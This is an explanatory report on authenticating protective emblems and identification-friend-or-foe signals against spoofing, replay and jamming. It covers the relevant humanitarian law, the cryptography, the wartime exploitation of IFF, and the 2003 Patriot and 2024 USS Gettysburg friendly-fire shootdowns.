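# Authenticating protected-status signals against spoofing in machine perception

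## Protected status, its signals and what authentication means

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, forbids attacks on certain people and things, among them civilians, the wounded, soldiers who surrender, medics, hospitals and ambulances. This protection is called protected status, and it helps them only if an attacker recognises them. States have therefore agreed to make the status visible with a red cross, red crescent or red crystal on a white background, known as protective emblems. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is developing a digital emblem for servers and networks, and its *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems* describes this emblem as a way to signal legal protection in cyberspace.

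Sensors and software now help recognise protected status, so an adversary can attack the signal or the machine's interpretation of the scene when no signal arrives. Friendly aircraft raise the same technical problem, although they have no protected status and the enemy may lawfully shoot them down. Their own side uses identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio question with a coded answer, to avoid firing on them.

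### Status follows function

The central text is Additional Protocol I (ICRC edition), a 1977 treaty that extends the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Article 12 obliges the warring parties to respect and protect medical units at all times. Article 8 defines these units by their purpose, which can be finding, moving, diagnosing or treating the wounded and sick, or preventing disease, so a tent can qualify as well as a city hospital. Vehicles qualify while they are used only for medical transport. Article 41 protects fighters who are in the enemy's power, who clearly express an intention to surrender, or who are defenceless because of wounds or sickness, as long as they attempt neither a hostile act nor an escape. It covers anyone the attacker recognises, or should recognise in the circumstances, as meeting these conditions, so a poor sensor is not automatically an excuse.

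To qualify for special medical protection, a civilian hospital must not only serve a medical function but also belong to a party to the conflict or have that party's recognition and authorisation. Gillard (2026), in *Addressing the crisis of medical care in armed conflict*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, found little significant practice under this rule; states seem willing to extend parts of the protection to all health facilities regardless. A flat where residents treat casualties on the spot lacks the special protection, but it is still a civilian object and an attacker may not target it as such. According to Just Security's *Technology and the ICRC's GC IV 2025 Commentary*, the ICRC now reads the Fourth Geneva Convention as forbidding the disruption of a hospital's computers, and as covering ambulances without a crew if they travel in convoy and do only medical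 work.

The emblem does not create this legal protection. *Digitalizing the Red Cross, Red Crescent and Red Crystal Emblems* (Rodenhäuser, Vignati and colleagues, 2022) illustrates its function with a hypothetical pilot whose planners have mistaken a hospital for a military warehouse. She sees a red cross on the roof and aborts the attack. Without the cross, the hospital would have had the same legal protection but would probably have been destroyed. There are nevertheless good reasons not to display the emblem. The emblem chapter of the Chatham House paper notes that armies leave some front-line medical posts unmarked because a marking would reveal a camouflaged position. In Afghanistan, Danish forces recommended that medics stop displaying the emblem after a series of Taliban attacks on medical vehicles and personnel.

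A marked hospital can lose its special protection, but Rao and Breitegger (2025), in *Reaffirming IHL's specific protection of hospitals*, set out conditions that must all be met first. The hospital must be used, outside its humanitarian duties, for acts harmful to the enemy, such as serving as an arms store, an observation post or a shelter for healthy combatants. The opponent must then give a warning, with a reasonable time limit whenever appropriate, and the warning must go unheeded. Sentries at the door, light weapons for self-defence and wounded fighters in the beds do not count as harmful acts. Rao and Breitegger, legal advisers at the ICRC, hold that military necessity cannot excuse a missing warning, but Gillard records that some military manuals make an exception for troops returning fire that comes from inside the hospital.

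Even after a warning is ignored, the building, or more often some rooms in it, may be attacked only if it has also become a military objective. This means that it contributes effectively to military action and that its destruction or capture offers a definite military advantage. Gillard gives the example of fighters in tunnels who tap the electricity of the hospital above them. That harms the enemy, but it probably does not make the hospital a military objective. Even if it is one, the attacker must still weigh the expected harm to patients against the military gain. Protection can arguably also return once the misuse stops. A hospital's status can therefore change from week to week and differ between wings, and a sign on the roof can convey very little of that.

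### Attacks on signals, and the tools against them

*Spoofing* means sending a false signal that the receiver takes for a genuine one, as when an ammunition lorry carries a painted red cross. *Replay* means recording a genuine signal and sending it again later or from another place. The attacker doesn't need to understand the signal, and could tape a sentry's password in an unknown language and play it back the next night. *Jamming* means drowning out the genuine signal with noise.

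*Challenge and response* protects against replay. The checker sends a fresh random number, and the other side must return an answer that only a holder of the secret key can compute from it, so a recording of an earlier answer fails. A *message authentication code* is a short tag that the sender computes from a message and a secret key. A receiver with the same key repeats the calculation and compares the results. Two bank branches that share a key can detect an altered payment order this way. However, anyone who can check a tag can also produce one. This is acceptable among friendly aircraft, but if a hospital gave the same key to every army in a war, each army could forge emblems that the others would accept.

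A *digital signature* avoids the difficulty by using two linked keys. The hospital signs with a private key that only it holds, and anyone can check the signature with the public key, which cannot be used to sign. The checker still has to know whose public key it is. A *certificate* is a signed statement, for example from a health ministry, that the key belongs to that hospital. *Revocation* cancels a certificate before its expiry date, as a bank blocks a stolen card.

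All of this depends on a top-level authority, because even a cryptographically sound certificate is worth little if nobody has appointed the office that issued it. The weak point is administrative, and Chatham House cites a 2024 expert consultation of the Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement, which concluded that most states had not made sufficiently clear which authority authorises use of the emblem and supervises it in wartime.

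### Five properties

Later cases differ in technology, but the same five properties serve to judge them all.

- *Authenticity*: the signal comes from the party it names, and nobody has altered it.
- *Freshness*: the sender produced the signal now, so it is not a replay.
- *Binding*: the signal belongs to the very object or device the observer is looking at. A valid emblem for a hospital does not cover the barracks across the street.
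- *Availability*: a genuine signal reaches the observer despite faults, darkness or jamming.
- *Covert verification*: the observer can check the signal without revealing to anyone that a check took place.

Most of these appear in some form in *Digital Emblems* (Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues, 2026), a working draft of requirements at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards. The draft requires binding wherever a standard provides for validation, so the check must ensure that the issuer made the emblem for that particular asset. A validity window, which helps with freshness, is optional. Any authorisation scheme must account for stolen keys, for example through revocation or credentials that expire quickly.

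Fainchtein and colleagues explain why a protective signal needs covert verification, even though this protects the attacker. The people who check emblems in war intend to attack whatever turns out to be unprotected. If checking gave them away, a defender could use the emblem as an intrusion alarm, and attackers would stop checking. Rodenhäuser and colleagues report that cyber operators in the ICRC's consultations also wanted to probe for an emblem without standing out as a potential threat.

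These properties conflict. Challenge and response gives good freshness, but the challenge is a transmission that can reveal its sender. If the hospital broadcasts a signed statement instead, an observer can read it without transmitting, but freshness then depends on a timestamp and synchronized clocks. Short-lived credentials limit the damage from a stolen key, but they expire sooner when shelling cuts the hospital's connection to the office that renews them.

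### Genuine is not the same as true

A signature makes a message *tamper-evident*, meaning that a checker can detect forgery or alteration, but it does not prevent tampering. An adversary can still change a signed emblem, which makes the check fail, or block it entirely, which leaves the observer with nothing to check. A signature is also evidence only about what it covers. Fainchtein and colleagues describe a diplomatic pouch whose emblem a customs officer has validated. A signed record of that validation does not show that nobody opened the pouch.

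A signal can be genuine even when the claim it makes is false, and this problem predates computers. The Fourth Geneva Convention required states to give civilian hospitals a certificate confirming that the premises were not used for harmful acts. Gillard points out that states issued the certificate in peacetime, so it could not show how a building was used once war had begun. Even a perfect digital signature would not have shown that. The accusation that a hospital is hiding fighters is no easier to check. Gillard finds no arrangement for independent verification, and it is often one side's word against that of the medical staff and patients, sometimes after the attack.

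### Recognition without a signal

Where no signal exists, a machine has to go by appearance. An image classifier takes a picture as a grid of numbers, passes them through many layers of weighted sums and simple thresholds, and returns a score for each possible label, such as "ambulance" or "lorry". Training on labelled pictures adjusts the weights until the right label usually scores highest. An object detector also locates things by returning boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. It discards boxes that score below a chosen threshold, so it can miss an ambulance as well as mislabel it. An *adversarial example* is an input altered on purpose to make a machine-learning model give the wrong output. In the textbook case, a model $f$ labels a picture $x$ correctly, and an adversary finds a picture $x'$ so close to $x$ that a person would give both the same label, but $f(x') \neq f(x)$.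 Accidental mud on a red cross may cause the same mistake, but it isn't an adversarial example. Cryptography can't directly help here, because an ordinary photograph of a roof has no signature to check.

### One hospital, four signals

Suppose a hospital broadcasts a signed statement of its protected status, with the time and its location, and an enemy drone receives it.

A genuine signal has a valid signature, a certificate in force, a current time and a location that matches the building below. The observer may then infer that the named authority vouches for this hospital now. The observer still doesn't know whether someone is storing shells in the basement. The ICRC's *The protection of hospitals during armed conflicts* explains that, in case of doubt, the law requires the attacker to presume that nobody is using a medical unit for harmful acts.

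If the signal is forged, the signature fails. The observer may then infer that the message, as received, did not come from the party it names, but not that the building is military. A third party may have sent the forgery, or interference may have garbled a genuine message. A real hospital whose authorisation never came through might even have forged the signal in desperation, and it would still be treating patients.

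A replayed signal is more deceptive because its signature is valid. For example, someone could record a hospital's broadcast and send it from an artillery depot. An observer who tests only authenticity will spare the depot. One who also tests freshness and binding will notice the old timestamp or the wrong location, and may infer that the signal is not evidence that this place is protected now. The hospital that first sent the signal remains protected.

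The observer learns least when the signal is absent. The building may be a depot, or it may be a hospital with a dead generator, a jammed transmitter, no authorisation, or a director who fears that the emblem draws fire. The observer then has to rely on other evidence, which can mislead even when nobody intends it to. Gillard describes how the arrival of many wounded soldiers can produce a cluster of mobile-phone signals that looks to the enemy like a communications unit.

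### The two errors

An observer can err by sparing an impostor or by striking people who are protected. Sparing an impostor can get people killed, as when fighters open fire from a vehicle posing as an ambulance. This is perfidy in law if they feigned protection in order to kill. Each known misuse also makes soldiers less willing to trust the next emblem. The second error kills patients and medical staff and can leave a district without care.

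Stricter checking rejects more fake signals but also more genuine ones. A drone that accepts only signals less than a minute old will reject more replayed signals, but also more of those from hospitals whose clocks run slow. Good cryptography reduces this tradeoff because it makes forgery very hard while still letting genuine signals pass, but it helps only sites whose signals work and reach the drone.

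Some arithmetic shows how much the silent sites matter. Take a town of 1,000 buildings of which 20 are medical, and suppose that valid signals from 12 of those 20 reach the observer and that no impostor transmits. Among the 988 silent buildings, 8 are medical. Silence has lowered the chance that a given building is medical from 2 per cent to about 0.8 per cent, which is some evidence and far from proof. A rule that treated silence as proof would strip protection from 8 of the town's 20 medical sites. In general, if a share $p$ of buildings is medical and a share $a$ of those gets a valid signal through, then

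$$P(\text{medical} \mid \text{silent}) = \frac{p(1-a)}{p(1-a) + (1-p)}.$$

As jamming pushes $a$ towards zero, the result returns to $p$, and the absence of a signal carries no information. An adversary who can jam signals can therefore make every hospital in the area look like any other building.

Under Additional Protocol I, an attacker may not infer from a missing signal that a target is unprotected. Article 12 requires a party to respect a hospital even if it has not been notified of the hospital's location. Article 56 likewise protects dams and nuclear power stations that do not display their special sign of three orange circles. Article 50 requires the attacker to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt, and Article 57 requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. A missing or invalid emblem is therefore a reason to keep checking by other means,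 and Article 57 also requires the attacker to cancel or suspend the strike if it becomes apparent, even late, that the target has special protection.

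## Identification friend or foe: how it was exploited and how cryptography answered

Air forces have been building machine-readable "do not shoot" signals since the late 1930s, and their enemies have worked against them for almost as long. Mistakes can kill even when no enemy causes them. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There* (1993), a study for the US Congress, attributed 24 per cent of American combat deaths in the 1991 Gulf War to friendly fire and suggested that 15 to 20 per cent may be normal.

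### From question to answer

A radar echo shows that something is there, but not whose side it is on. The first attempts to identify friendly craft altered the echo. In 1937 British engineers ran a wire along the fuselage of a few test aircraft and switched it on and off, so that the blip grew and shrank in a known pattern. This worked for a single aircraft, but the patterns of several aircraft in a group would have run together. In 1939 the US Navy tried rotating rods on a destroyer. This method had the same limitation, and an enemy could easily have copied it.

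Engineers then turned to the transponder, a radio that sends a pulse when it receives one. Early transponders responded to the radar's own pulses, on the radar's frequency. But new radars kept appearing on new frequencies, and *AP1093D*, a British service manual, records that by 1941 a different system was clearly needed. From then on, a separate radio, the interrogator, sent the pulses that triggered the transponder.

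The Office of Technology Assessment describes the exchange in Mark XII, the American system of the 1960s:

1. The radar detects an object in a certain direction.
2. The interrogator, whose antenna points the same way as the radar's, sends a coded group of pulses at 1,030 megahertz. In the unencrypted modes, the gap between two pulses tells the transponder which question it is.
3. Antennas leak to the sides, so some interrogators also send a suppressor pulse in every direction except the one they are asking about. A transponder that receives this pulse more strongly than the query stays silent.
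4. The transponder replies at 1,090 megahertz in all directions. An ordinary reply has twelve time slots, each with or without a pulse, which allows $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ different codes.
5. The interrogator matches the reply to the direction of the radar beam, and the operator's screen marks that blip as a friend.

Binding a reply to an aircraft thus depends mostly on where the antenna is pointing, and is weakest when aircraft fly close together. Radio waves travel about 300 metres per microsecond, so a reply, which is a train of pulses lasting about 20 microseconds, is about 6 kilometres long. If two aircraft in the same beam are at nearly the same distance from the interrogator, their replies overlap and it may be unable to read either.

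A valid answer identifies an aircraft as friendly, but a missing answer leaves its identity unknown. How a crew treats a silent aircraft depends on what the crew is defending. The US Navy's wartime rule is that an aircraft approaching a carrier must prove that it is friendly or at least harmless, because a single attacker can cripple the ship. Fighters covering a wide area presume the opposite, because further layers of defence can still engage any aircraft they let pass. An air ambulance without a transponder would therefore be in much more danger near a carrier than in an area covered by fighters.

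### Locating a friend and imitating one

An early transponder answered every suitable pulse, whoever had sent it. An enemy could therefore learn to send the answer and fly through the defences as a friend. The enemy could also send the question, or listen while someone else sent it, and use the answers to locate the aircraft. Those answers are genuine, so making them harder to forge would not prevent this. The Office of Technology Assessment calls imitating a friend "spoofing" and drawing information out of the system "exploitation". A false question is also a spoofed signal in the broader sense, but its purpose is to locate a friend. The wartime cases that follow all involve locating aircraft.

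The Germans discovered the method by accident. According to an account on the U.S. Department of Defense website, crews of a German radar called Dora Insel noticed an odd shape on their screens whenever an Allied mission came within range. They ignored it at first, then traced it to the Allied transponders, whose frequency happened to match their radar's. Instructors used captured sets to teach crews to read this "Flamme" (flame). Different reply patterns let the crews tell Allied units apart, and because the transponder sent its own pulse, the radar's effective range almost doubled.

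The evidence about British bombers in particular is weaker. In Australian Aviation's *Short Finals*, the magazine's technology writer Carlo Kopp states that crews had instructions to leave their transponders on over Germany and that the Germans soon exploited this. His letter was written decades later and is weak evidence that such an order existed.

The British also used the method. Perfectos, a device for Mosquito night fighters, triggered the German transponder, called Erstling, and displayed the bearing of its reply. It needed only a working transponder, whereas an older device, Serrate, could detect German fighters only when their radar was on, and made almost no contacts after the Luftwaffe changed radars in mid-1944.

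In the Royal Air Force Historical Society's *Journal 28* (2003), Martin Streetly dates No 169 Squadron's first Perfectos sortie to 27 November 1944 and notes that the first version was poor at direction finding. In the same issue, Alfred Price describes how a Mosquito crew used Perfectos to pick up a German reply on the night of 20/21 March 1945, chased the aircraft for ten minutes, saw that it was a Messerschmitt 110 and shot it down. Streetly reports that the fighters of No 100 Group, the RAF's electronic warfare force, claimed 258 aircraft in air combat, but that figure covers every method they used, so it is unclear how much Perfectos achieved overall.

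In Vietnam the Americans interrogated the transponders of North Vietnamese MiG fighters. According to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, EC-121D radar aircraft carried an interrogator called QRC-248 from May 1967, and it assisted in all four MiG kills that October. The Combat Tree programme later put an interrogator in American fighters. According to a post in the forum thread *qrc 248 and combat tree an apx 81*, which cites declassified American sources, it first appeared on a small number of F-4D Phantoms, perhaps eight, in about late 1971.

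TACAIRNET's *How Combat Tree Made the F-4 Phantom II the Deadliest Fighter* (2017) explains that the MiGs carried transponders so that their own ground controllers and missile crews would not mistake them for Americans. When the North Vietnamese discovered Combat Tree, they told pilots to switch the transponders on only when absolutely necessary, which TACAIRNET says exposed the pilots to their own side's missiles. *Making a MiG-Killer* (Hankins, 2019) reports that switching off also cut pilots off from their ground controllers, who had been their chief advantage. Hankins presents the switching off as a reaction to Teaball, an American control centre that combined radar with intercepted communications. He credits Teaball with 13 of the 21 MiGs that US Air Force Phantoms shot down between August and October 1972, so TACAIRNET's claim that Combat Tree made the Phantom the war's deadliest fighter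 should be treated with some caution.

*TEA BALL*, a declassified memoir from the US National Security Agency, recounts that when MiGs took off without using their radios, the North Vietnamese still had to tell their missile units where the aircraft would pass so that the units would recognize them. The Americans intercepted those warnings and sent fighters to the same places.

American pilots distrusted their own transponders too, although Mark XII had an encrypted mode. Several told the Office of Technology Assessment that during the Vietnam War they switched off their transponders as soon as they entered enemy airspace. Others had done so more recently near potentially hostile forces around the Mediterranean. They feared that a query from the enemy, or from their own side, would trigger a reply that gave them away. For the defender, a transponder that is switched off has the same effect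 as one that is jammed.

### Encrypted questions and changing codes

Work on an encrypted mode began in 1954 and led to Mode 4 of Mark XII. A Mode 4 query opens with four timing pulses, followed by up to 32 pulses of encrypted data. The transponder uses its secret key to check that the query comes from a friendly interrogator, and ignores it otherwise. It replies to a valid query with three pulses, sent after one of 16 possible delays. Mode 4 therefore authenticates both the query, which protects the aircraft from an enemy trying to locate it, and the reply, which protects the defenders from an enemy trying to pass as a friend.

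Mode 4 gave weaker protection against replayed queries. According to European Security & Defence, a military magazine, it changed its code once a day. An enemy could replay a recorded query until the next change. The Office of Technology Assessment also warned that modern electronics could send scores of guessed queries a second.

The US Navy had flight-tested a remedy in the late 1960s, and engineers later planned it for a successor called Mark XV. Every set would hold the same secret seed $K$ and a precise clock. In time interval $t$ it would compute the current code

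$$k_t = f(K,t),$$

where $f$ is a function whose output an outsider without $K$ cannot predict. With a new code every second, a recording would be useless almost at once. The difficulty is that thousands of aircraft, ships and missile batteries must agree on the time.

The United States cancelled Mark XV in December 1990 because of its complexity and cost. The armed forces had forecast a need for at least 17,000 sets, and the price would have kept some vehicles from getting one. Incomplete coverage is a bigger problem for question-and-answer IFF than for most equipment, because the system is useful only when nearly every friend in the area can answer.

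Mode 5, which the Pentagon started in 1995, returned to time-dependent codes. European Security & Defence reports that its codes change every few seconds and that the reply can also carry the aircraft's identity and its position from satellite navigation. An interrogator could in principle compare that position with the radar blip, which would strengthen binding as long as the aircraft's satellite fix is right. Aircraft carry one antenna on top and one underneath so that a query can reach them from any side, which helps availability.

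*Mark XIIA Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) Mode 5*, a fiscal 2007 report by the Pentagon's test office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), says that each transponder waits a random time before it replies, so that replies from aircraft flying close together do not distort one another. The delay helps availability, because the replies arrive in readable form, and binding, because the operator can tell which aircraft sent each reply.

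The other feature is the *lethal interrogation*, a special query that a shooter sends just before releasing a weapon, as a last attempt to get a valid reply. A transponder answers it even in standby, so the pilot can stay silent for most of a flight and still reply to this query. This improves availability but gives the pilot less control over when the aircraft transmits, which makes it more important that the query is authentic. The query cannot help an aircraft whose transponder has no power or has broken down.

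No feature makes IFF verification fully covert, because a friendly transponder has to receive the query. The Office of Technology Assessment lists ways to hide the shooter better by making the query harder to notice, such as using low power, short transmissions and signals spread thinly over a wide band of frequencies.

### Mode 5 under test

Mode 5 was meant to improve resistance to spoofing, but in its report for fiscal 2005, DOT&E found that the National Security Agency's certification of the cryptographic computers had been delayed because the basic Mode 5 reply "was considered vulnerable to spoofing". The agency and NATO had approved a solution, which engineers were installing but nobody had yet tested. DOT&E did not describe the weakness, so its report leaves unclear whether the fault lay in the encryption or in the form of the reply. Navy tests had also produced false targets, a problem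 still unsolved at the time.

The reports for fiscal 2007, 2009 and 2014 no longer mention the spoofing weakness, and all describe Mode 5 as allowing encryption certified by the agency. They focus instead on whether the equipment functioned and whether sets from different makers worked with one another. The Navy had approved limited production in 2006 based on a restricted test of equipment that did not meet every NATO and American standard.

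A full operational test planned for July 2009 was reduced to an assessment because the Air Force's F-15 fighters were not ready. DOT&E's report for that year lists false targets, reliability below the required level, incompatibilities with the Navy's Aegis air-defence system, and targets that swapped identities on the screen. Swapped identities are a binding failure, because the operator sees the friend's label on the wrong aircraft even if both replies are genuine and current.

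The next large test with public results took place off the US East Coast in June 2013, with 272 flights by American and allied aircraft. DOT&E's *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF*, the report for fiscal 2014, found that a range of Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps equipment worked together. But Aegis and the Army's Patriot missile system, which both shoot down aircraft, needed to improve their use of the lethal interrogation. Aegis could not join the test at the scheduled start because the published instructions for starting its Mode 5 interrogator were wrong. Some command aircraft and ground stations also could not pass a Mode 5 identification directly over Link 16, the military data network, so one unit might know that an aircraft was friendly and have no quick way to tell another.

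The Pentagon was then aiming for full capability in fiscal 2020. NATO withdrew its certification of Mode 4 on 30 June 2020, leaving Mode 5 as the alliance's only standard military IFF. India and South Africa, among others, went on using Mode 4. Old sets cannot use Mode 5, so each NATO member has had to refit its own aircraft, ships and batteries. In January 2022 European Security & Defence reported that NATO had refitted its E-3A radar aircraft but would not predict when all its members would finish. Meanwhile, forces have continued to shoot down friendly aircraft with missiles.

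### The price of shared keys

IFF cryptography depends on a secret shared by all friendly forces and kept from the enemy. Those forces have to deliver the secret to thousands of sets, guard it on the way and replace it before it expires. Mark XII used printed keys and a mechanical device for entering them. Some US Army air-defence units in Europe practised less with the equipment, complaining that the keys were too onerous to handle. The Office of Technology Assessment was not entirely convinced, since the keys had only the fairly low classification "confidential", and it suspected that the users' attitude was part of the problem.

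Electronic distribution removes much of this burden. A central office can broadcast partial keys over open radio, and a local computer turns them into the real keys. There is no paper to steal and no person needs to know the keys, but the local computer must be protected instead.

Key expiry also has a drawback, because an aircraft that misses an update cannot give a valid answer. Capture of a set does more damage when all users share keys than when each has a separate secret. If the enemy captures one set with its keys intact, it may be able to question friendly aircraft and pose as one when questioned, and the whole system stays compromised until every unit has new keys.

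Changing the keys only partly removes the risk of sharing IFF with a temporary ally. In the Gulf War the United States fought beside Syria, whose army had the same Soviet tanks as Iraq's. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that a temporary ally needs the keys to avoid friendly fire, and that the United States can shut it out afterwards by changing them. But the United States cannot take back the ally's knowledge of the equipment, and a former ally that keeps the hardware can generate its own keys and have good IFF in the next war, perhaps on the other side. The study suggested giving such allies a simpler version, or assigning each ally a separate area where it handles its own identification.

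### Why a neutral hospital cannot join

If a hospital asked for an IFF transponder, the army that might bomb it would have to supply the keys. No sensible commander would agree, because the hospital usually stands on ground controlled by that army's enemy, whose soldiers could take the transponder and use it to protect their own aircraft. The transponder's reply would also be false, because it would identify the hospital as a friend of one side, when its protection doesn't depend on being one. Pilots from any other force would get no reply, since the transponder ignores queries made without the right key.

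A medical key, separate from the military ones, would solve part of this. One key shared by all armies would bring back the forgery problem that digital signatures avoid. If the hospital instead shared a different secret with each army, an army would gain nothing by forging answers, because only it would accept them. But the hospital would need an arrangement with every force that might attack it, including armed groups that did not exist when the war began. An army would also have to query the hospital, so it could not verify the hospital's status covertly. Records of the exchange would not prove to an investigator that the hospital had replied, because the army can compute valid answers itself.

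Civil aviation took the opposite approach. An airliner's transponder uses frequencies inherited from military IFF but replies to any interrogation, without a secret key. This suits civilian operators who want everyone to be able to identify their aircraft, but it gives no assurance that the reply is true. When aviation authorities began to introduce Mode S, which gives each aircraft a permanent number, the US armed forces objected that foreign observers could use it to track individual military aircraft for years. The Office of Technology Assessment replied that any system that clearly identifies airliners will expose military aircraft anyway, because observers will assume that any aircraft not identifying itself is military. It thought this might be an unavoidable consequence of protecting civil aircraft from accidental attack.

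## Friendly aircraft shot down despite IFF, 2003 to 2026

IFF can fail without enemy interference. In 2003 and 2024, American crews shot down friendly aircraft although nobody had forged, replayed or jammed a signal. Investigators attributed the 2003 failure mainly to a silent transponder and a computer's classification rules. In 2024, the reported IFF faults were aboard the ship that fired.

### A Tornado over Kuwait

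In the first days of the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile hit the Royal Air Force Tornado bomber ZG710 at about 18,000 feet, killing the pilot and navigator. ZG710 was the second of two Tornados returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait and had just begun its descent. Some accounts date the shootdown to 22 March 2003 and others to 23 March because it happened at 2348 on the 22nd in Greenwich time and 0248 on the 23rd in Kuwait, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry.

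The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Their computer labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on a radar's transmissions, and the symbol on the screen showed it coming straight at them. They got no reply to an IFF query and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

The inquiry board concluded that ZG710's IFF had a fault its crew did not know about. Ground crew had tested the encrypted Mode 4 before engine start, and the navigator had checked the switches at the right times. A British missile unit that regularly queried departing aircraft had also logged no fault. Yet the board found no firm evidence that the Tornado answered any query during the mission. It thought a power supply failure was the most likely explanation, because some power failures gave no warning in the cockpit. The board inferred this from the lack of evidence of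 any reply and from the causes it could exclude, such as external damage or the navigator switching the set off. The RAF had a procedure for aircraft that had lost IFF, but a crew unaware of the failure could not follow it.

Coalition aircraft also used Mode 1, an unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the battery's interrogator. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached their battalion headquarters by radio relay through a neighbouring battery and saw little of the wider air picture. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, points out that the battery therefore depended on Mode 4 alone for identification, and Mode 4 failed. The board counted the missing Mode 1 codes as a contributory factor, though a power failure in the Tornado might have disabled Mode 1 too.

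The computer recognised missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and were so broad that a Tornado following the published speeds and heights for its return to base could meet them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Because the missing reply had already contributed to the missile label, a crew who took it as confirmation of that label were counting some of the same evidence twice.

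US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's transponder failure and found that the crew had followed their procedures (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). The British board agreed that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the shot, but listed the transponder as one of eight contributory factors, most of them in Patriot's rules, training and equipment. Caplin (2004), the defence minister who reported the findings to Parliament, also said there was no single cause. The British account is more persuasive, since a transponder fault alone does not make an aircraft look like a missile.

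### Trust in the computer's label

The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. The board found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's path changed. But the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had concentrated on generic threats, with little attention to false alarms.

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the logic of the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where the traffic is denser and more ambiguous, and Hawley calls its algorithms "brittle" because they could not handle unusual cases reliably. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who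 worked on Patriot for decades, had warned the Army in 1992 about relying on the automatic mode.

According to the British summary, the crew launched the missile that hit the Tornado, so people took part in the decision. But in Hawley's view, an automated system operated by a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

Patriot shot down a second friendly aircraft, a US Navy F/A-18, in the same war. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders kept Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby so that they could check again before any shot. Then electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion level ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. He did not know, or had forgotten, that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile for the interceptor's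 seeker to find, and it found the F/A-18 instead. Of Patriot's eleven engagements in the war, nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found Patriot's largely automatic operation poorly suited to skies full of friendly aircraft and recommended more operator control. Hawley doubts that more operator control is enough, because people are bad at supervising a machine that is nearly always right. He quotes a general who described the work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The Army began teaching crews to question the computer's classifications. In 2017, however, Hawley reported that training was not much longer than before and that similar errors still occurred in tests, particularly when events did not follow the script.

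### USS Gettysburg

The US Navy cruiser Gettysburg, which was in charge of air defence for the carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts in the Red Sea, fired two missiles at F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier. Both crew members of the first jet ejected before the missile hit and survived. The second crew watched a missile follow them until its motor burned out and it passed one or two aircraft lengths behind. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) adds that the ship targeted a third jet but did not fire at it, and puts the shots at 11:25 to 11:26 p.m. Greenwich time on 21 December 2024. The Navy uses the local date, 22 December.

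The Navy released its investigation in December 2025 with heavy redactions. In passages quoted in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, sailors describe frequent, intermittent IFF failures of several kinds:

- The display showed stale IFF "video", the picture of replies on the operator's screen. This is a failure of freshness.
- Mode 5 replies did not appear, which is a failure of availability.
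- The system did not match IFF replies with tracks from the Cooperative Engagement Capability, a network through which ships and aircraft pool their radar data. This is a failure of binding.

The sailors also mentioned "spiral tracks". Mode 5's encryption protects the radio exchange, but it cannot help if the ship's own equipment then loses, delays or misplaces the answer. Aegis, which the cruiser carried, had already shown problems with Mode 5 in the 2009 assessment, perhaps because of different faults.

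The Link 16 data network should have offered a second way to recognise the jets, because aircraft use it to report their position and identity. It went down at about 6 p.m. that day and came back just after 9, more than two hours before the shots, so the outage alone cannot explain the error. But investigators also found that Link 16 had performed poorly on Gettysburg for weeks. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at the research organisation RAND, who says the ship had deficiencies in both its IFF and its equipment for these position reports.

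The crew's other sources of information were also weak. A helicopter landing on the cruiser had forced the crew to reduce radar coverage until shortly before the shots, and the radar aircraft overhead had a malfunction. The watch in the combat information centre had just changed, and according to The Washington Times (2025), the new operators did not know that the IFF was malfunctioning. This made the missing replies much more misleading, because an operator who thinks the equipment works may take a missing reply as evidence about the aircraft.

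The equipment had not identified the two jets, so the screens showed them as "unknown". Some observers on the cruiser believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed, and the team mistook the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles like those Yemen's Houthi forces had been firing at the ships. After the first shot, someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, one of the officers on duty, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes.

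U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) gives three official reasons for the misidentification: too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser (sailors did not step in to correct mistakes), and poor cohesion in the strike group. It does not mention IFF. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) states that no mechanical failure contributed, but then lists the IFF and radar malfunctions among the reasons the jets appeared as unknown.

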